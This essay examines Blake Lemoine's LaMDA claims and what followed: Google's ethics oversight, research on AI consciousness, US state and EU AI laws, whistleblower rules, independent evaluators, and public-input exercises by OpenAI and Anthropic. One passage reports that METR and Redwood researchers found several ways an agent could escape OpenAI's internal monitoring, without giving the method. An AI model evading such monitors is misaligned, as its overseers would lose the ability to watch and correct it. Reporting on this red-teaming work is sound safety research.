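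These events support Lemoine's account of June 2022, in which ethics staff could advise but not decide. They give little support to his claim that Google pushes out objectors, because Turner campaigned openly inside the company for months and chose to leave. Revenue was also not the only motive for the contract. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products, while OpenAI, Microsoft and others accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). Lemoine had worried about companies having too much power over AI, but in this case Google gave up some of its power to a government.

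### Google's later research on consciousness

The newsletter DROIDS!! cites a Washington Post report of 1 July 2026, whose subtitle describes Google and other companies as "publicly embracing the search for AI consciousness". DeepMind has also hired Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who argues that we may never be able to tell whether an AI has become conscious (Faisal, 2026, *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious*). But Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at DeepMind, argues in a paper covered by 404 Media that no computational system will ever be conscious.

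This work counts against the attitude Lemoine attributed to Gennai, since there would be little point in hiring a philosopher to work on a question that no evidence could affect. It does not mean Google's verdict on LaMDA was wrong.

One of the new studies, from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, bears on his argument about values. Agüera y Arcas, the vice president who turned Lemoine down, founded the team. Developers often fine-tune chatbots not to claim to be conscious. *Google’s Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less ‘spiritual’* (Greene, 2026) reports that the team tested the effects of this training in four experiments on small models from Google and Meta. The team found that the training also changed the models' answers about which other things have minds, and moved those answers away from what people generally believe. When the researchers induced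 the models to claim to be conscious, the answers moved back.

The experiments suggest that a chatbot's denial of consciousness is as poor evidence as LaMDA's "Absolutely" was, because the developer has trained it to give that answer. They also show that a company's decision on one sensitive subject changed what its models say about others, apparently without anyone intending it. They do not show whether any model is conscious.

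### Who should judge an objection

Google has a reasonable case for keeping disputes like Lemoine's inside the company. Its statement on his dismissal cited "the need to safeguard product information". Testers have to push an unreleased system to behave as badly as it can, and they may record the results less frankly if any colleague can publish them. The reaction to Lemoine's transcript also shows how easily such material can mislead the public.

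Lemoine told TechTarget that the public's knowledge of what happens inside these companies was "100% dependent" on engineers "going rogue". That is an exaggeration, because Google had admitted several of LaMDA's faults in a published paper. But Google decided what went into that paper, and Gebru lost her job in a dispute over another one.

In a biography passage quoted in Turner's essay, Hassabis says that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch", and that he came to prefer earning trust and having a seat at the table. Turner replies that an executive with that seat faces the same pressure, and has shares in the company and friendships there to protect. In a shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

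Turner's argument is stronger. Confidentiality is a good reason not to give newspapers a transcript, but an outside reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement too. Turner's 25-page proposal shows that even an internal body could be made harder to ignore. Seven senior employees would have advised privately on military contracts, and a neutral auditor would have checked that customers kept to the terms. Google's leaders could still have overruled the seven, but the company's AI staff would have learned of each instance from a yearly report.

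## Lemoine's proposals for public oversight and what has been tried

Lemoine's case for outside oversight began with corporate secrecy. "It is not possible to regulate that which you do not know exists," he told TechTarget in July 2022. He thought companies used this secrecy to get the laws they wanted, a complaint he repeated to Mind Matters News. If he was right, a remedy has to cover unreleased systems and withstand corporate lobbying.

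### What he proposed

Lemoine gave his fullest list of remedies to the editor Greg Ruggiero in *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?*, an interview that YES! magazine published in August 2023. He put disclosure first, because independent groups cannot assess a system's risks without knowing what it is. He said companies should have to tell the public what went into a model and what they trained it to do, and compared this to food labelling. He thought they could do so without giving away trade secrets by publishing a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, training, testing and failures. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, he wanted to know what the company had considered when it built the safeguards and how often they failed.

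He also wanted rules on what AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as talk) may do and how people should monitor them. His example was a bank that turns GPT-4 into a virtual teller with the power to wire money. To deal with mass-produced falsehoods, he mentioned watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written, and legal liability for the harm AI systems cause. He wanted a publicly funded institute to develop safety techniques and put them in the public domain, since companies had too little incentive to do it themselves.

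Ruggiero asked whether only nationalisation could protect the public. Lemoine doubted that it would serve people better than a monopoly, because he thought the problem was centralised power, whoever held it. He preferred a balance between several parties, including the public, and asked the government for "the minimal amount of action necessary" to realign companies' incentives.

Lemoine did not explain how the public would get its share of the power. His proposals would inform people and protect them from some harms, but none would give them a say in how a chatbot talks about religion, which was his complaint in 2022.

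### How much he wanted to slow down

In July 2022 Lemoine still credited Google with being careful about the pace of development. Bove reported that by March 2023 Lemoine was calling the release of the new chatbots dangerous and asking for more rigorous testing first. In the YES! interview he said he wanted development slowed until people could catch up and pass meaningful regulation.

Yet he had not signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told Ruggiero that its demands would slow a few companies while the others caught up, and that a moratorium was not practical anyway. That objection is reasonable, but it applies much more strongly to his earlier suggestion to Futurism of shelving human-like AI for about thirty years. He cited the moratorium on human cloning as a precedent, but cloning never had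 the profit potential that chatbots have.

The positions are consistent if he wanted to shelve only systems built to imitate human feelings and let other language models continue under regulation. He also described himself as "on the fence" about the shelving proposal, and he did not say in either interview how anyone would enforce it.

### How much of the label exists

Several laws now require part of what Lemoine wanted on the label. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first from an American state. New York's RAISE Act followed, and according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The same firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a third, which the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026.

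| Law | What large developers must do | What it leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Where to set the safety thresholds, and what to redact as a trade secret |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish the same documents; report incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, subject to rules from a new state office |
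| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Meet similar duties, and pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Much the same, but with an outsider checking |
| EU AI Act, model rules since August 2025 | Publish a summary of the training data; give regulators technical documents on request; test the most powerful models | Which data to use, and which values to train into the model |

The California report must state a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that insulted Muslims in every conversation would not meet that definition. The law therefore does not require companies to publish the failure rates Lemoine asked about, except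 where the failure could be catastrophic. It also does not require them to publish their behaviour guidelines.

The list of ingredients is further along. An older California law requires developers to post documentation about their training data. Under the EU's more specific official template, developers list the largest web domains from which they collected text. That should help outsiders check Lemoine's claim that whole cultures are missing from the data.

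SB 53 also partly addresses his complaint about secrecy. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials can therefore learn of some dangers before a model is released, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public cannot.

### Employees who speak out

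Lemoine told TechTarget that the public depended on engineers who risked their careers, but the proposals he gave Ruggiero did not include protection for them. SB 53 provides some protection by barring developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also give employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company.

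Very little of this would have helped Lemoine. The law covers staff who work on critical safety risks, and his job was to test for bias. Neither biased answers nor a claim of sentience is a catastrophic risk, and newspapers are not among the permitted recipients. An older California law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law to certain authorities, might have covered his approach to Congress about religious discrimination, but not his release of the transcript.

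European law gives whistleblowers more protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, can protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act, or when the danger to the public is imminent. But that person must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, and nothing suggests that Google broke the law through the opinions LaMDA expressed.

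### Agents, watermarks, liability and a public institute

Lemoine's other proposals have made uneven progress. SB 53 covers AI agents only in extreme cases, such as when a model commits a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight and the damage exceeds $1 billion. His virtual teller could empty thousands of accounts before the law applied. Ordinary banking law would still cover the bank, and may be the better place for such a rule.

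The EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. A similar California law covers images, video and audio but not text, the medium that concerned Lemoine. A typical text watermark nudges the model's choices between similar words in a secret pattern. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and a propagandist can avoid it by using an open model that doesn't watermark its output.

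On liability, Lemoine said that a professor was suing OpenAI because its chatbot had falsely told people he was accused of sexual harassment. He seems to have merged two cases. ChatGPT did invent such an accusation against the law professor Jonathan Turley, but the lawsuit came from Mark Walters, a radio host it had falsely linked to embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot made mistakes. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply them. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The fines in the state laws punish a company for breaking reporting rules but do not compensate anyone it harms.

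Britain and the United States both set up public institutes to test AI in November 2023, three months after the interview. The British institute also publishes free testing tools, which is close to what Lemoine wanted, though he had endorsed something on the scale of "a Manhattan project". SB 53 also provides for a plan to create a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

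### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders more access than the law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI sets the scope jointly with them, can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

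Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had earlier been given such access and spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways an agent could escape monitoring. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The public learned of a fault inside a company without an unauthorized disclosure, which Lemoine had thought impossible in 2022.

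Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot ask them to leave, while Anthropic and OpenAI admitted their evaluators voluntarily. Because the evaluators look for dangerous behaviour, they could also miss a model's slant on religion or politics.

### Lobbying over the rules

New York's RAISE Act is good evidence for Lemoine's charge about lobbying. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul proposed to scale it back after the technology industry lobbied. She signed it in December, after lawmakers agreed to make the changes the following year. Her stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency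 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York seems to have dropped yearly independent audits from its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists them among the requirements, but Illinois's law of July 2026 was the first state law to require them. California also dropped them from its bill. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces an earlier version with yearly audits from 2030, though the successive versions do not show who wanted them removed. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

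The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 fits Lemoine's description better than those public bills about a technology everyone knew existed, because it was confidential until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

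So an AI company did draft rules for its own industry out of public view. But Lemoine had described regulators bargaining over technology they had never heard of, whereas Congress had a rival bill to compare with this one. His point about unequal knowledge still holds to a lesser extent, because the leading companies still have models stronger than any they have released.

### OpenAI's survey of a thousand people

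Disclosure and audits can influence how a company decides its AI should behave, as METR's findings did at OpenAI, but they leave the decision with the company. Food labels work partly because shoppers can buy something else, whereas someone who dislikes one chatbot's Western lean will find much the same lean in most of the others. Addressing Lemoine's complaint about "a dozen people" therefore requires letting other people help write the rules, which companies have tried on a small scale.

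OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from a principle Lemoine would have endorsed, that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

The participants ranked possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects, rather than commenting on OpenAI's Model Spec itself. Each of them saw between five and 20 questions, with four answers to each. They gave reasons for their rankings, rated a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own criteria. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because OpenAI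 chose the questions and had already trained the model on data about human preferences. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI looked in two ways for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. OpenAI reviewed both sets of proposals internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

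OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one change that OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate particular people or groups. The new wording allows such content for a broad audience on any subject, including a specific politician or party. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale manipulation. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it also intended to allow this but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

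The refusal is defensible, because people who judge one answer at a time cannot see what a million tailored messages would do to an election. But it also means OpenAI consulted the public without sharing power with it. The company decided which requests were too risky and did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

### Whose views survive

A survey also has to handle disagreement among its participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the participants' criteria in two versions. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including contradictory ones. The short version keeps at most four for each question, chosen because they were popular and compatible with each other. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives.

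One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another criterion was to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The short version includes a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but omits the Islamic context. This omission is a small example of what Lemoine feared, although the exercise was meant to prevent it.

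Averages hide a good deal of disagreement in the rest of the data too. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to predict which of two new answers people would prefer. The predictions matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The range of answers offered also matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that people choosing between similar model answers cannot reveal the main ways their values differ. OpenAI had a model write answers from different viewpoints, which helps, but this only covers viewpoints the model could produce.

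Anthropic had tried to protect minorities in an earlier exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), which it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Software grouped the participants by how they voted, and Anthropic favoured rules that had support across the groups, so that a large group could not simply outvote a small one. This method tends to leave out the subjects on which people are most divided. Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting rules and found it less biased on a standard test than one trained on the company's own rules. It did not adopt the public's rules for its products, though in 2024 it added a principle from the exercise about respect for disabled people.

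In 2026 Anthropic invited more than a dozen Christian leaders to its San Francisco office to consult them, according to *Pope's encyclical raises questions over who shapes AI* (Chandran, 2026). Chandran asks who decides which religions get a say. Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist who took part in the talks, expects AI to be customised for the cultures with enough power and wealth to demand it. A separate interfaith group has brought leaders of several religions together with Anthropic and OpenAI, and plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

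Lemoine's own advice to Google shows how hard it is to consult believers fairly. He told Mind Matters News that Google had trained LaMDA to treat all religious practices as morally equivalent, including praying to archangels and summoning demons. He wanted it to steer people away from "profane" practices, perhaps by treating demon summoning like a dangerous home experiment. Many Christians would agree with him, but an occultist would object that this builds one engineer's theology into a product for everybody.

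### Should governments decide?

There is a serious case for letting governments take the choice of an AI's values away from companies. Voters can remove a government but not the staff who write the Model Spec, and a law binds every company.

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", shows the risk. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts a model's answers. Critics said that the administration was imposing its own values in the name of neutrality. Any customer may specify what it buys, and the order does not govern what companies sell to anyone else. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for one large customer, so the government's preferences could easily shape the models everyone uses.

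The order also lets companies meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications and test results. Such disclosure is close to Lemoine's label, and is much easier to defend than a list of disfavoured ideas because people can judge the model's slant for themselves.

Egypt went further than a purchasing rule. According to Chandran, it banned the use of AI to interpret the Quran in 2026 because of concerns that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were moving Muslims towards Western values. The government was responding to the influence Lemoine had warned about, but it did so by deciding for believers what they may consult.
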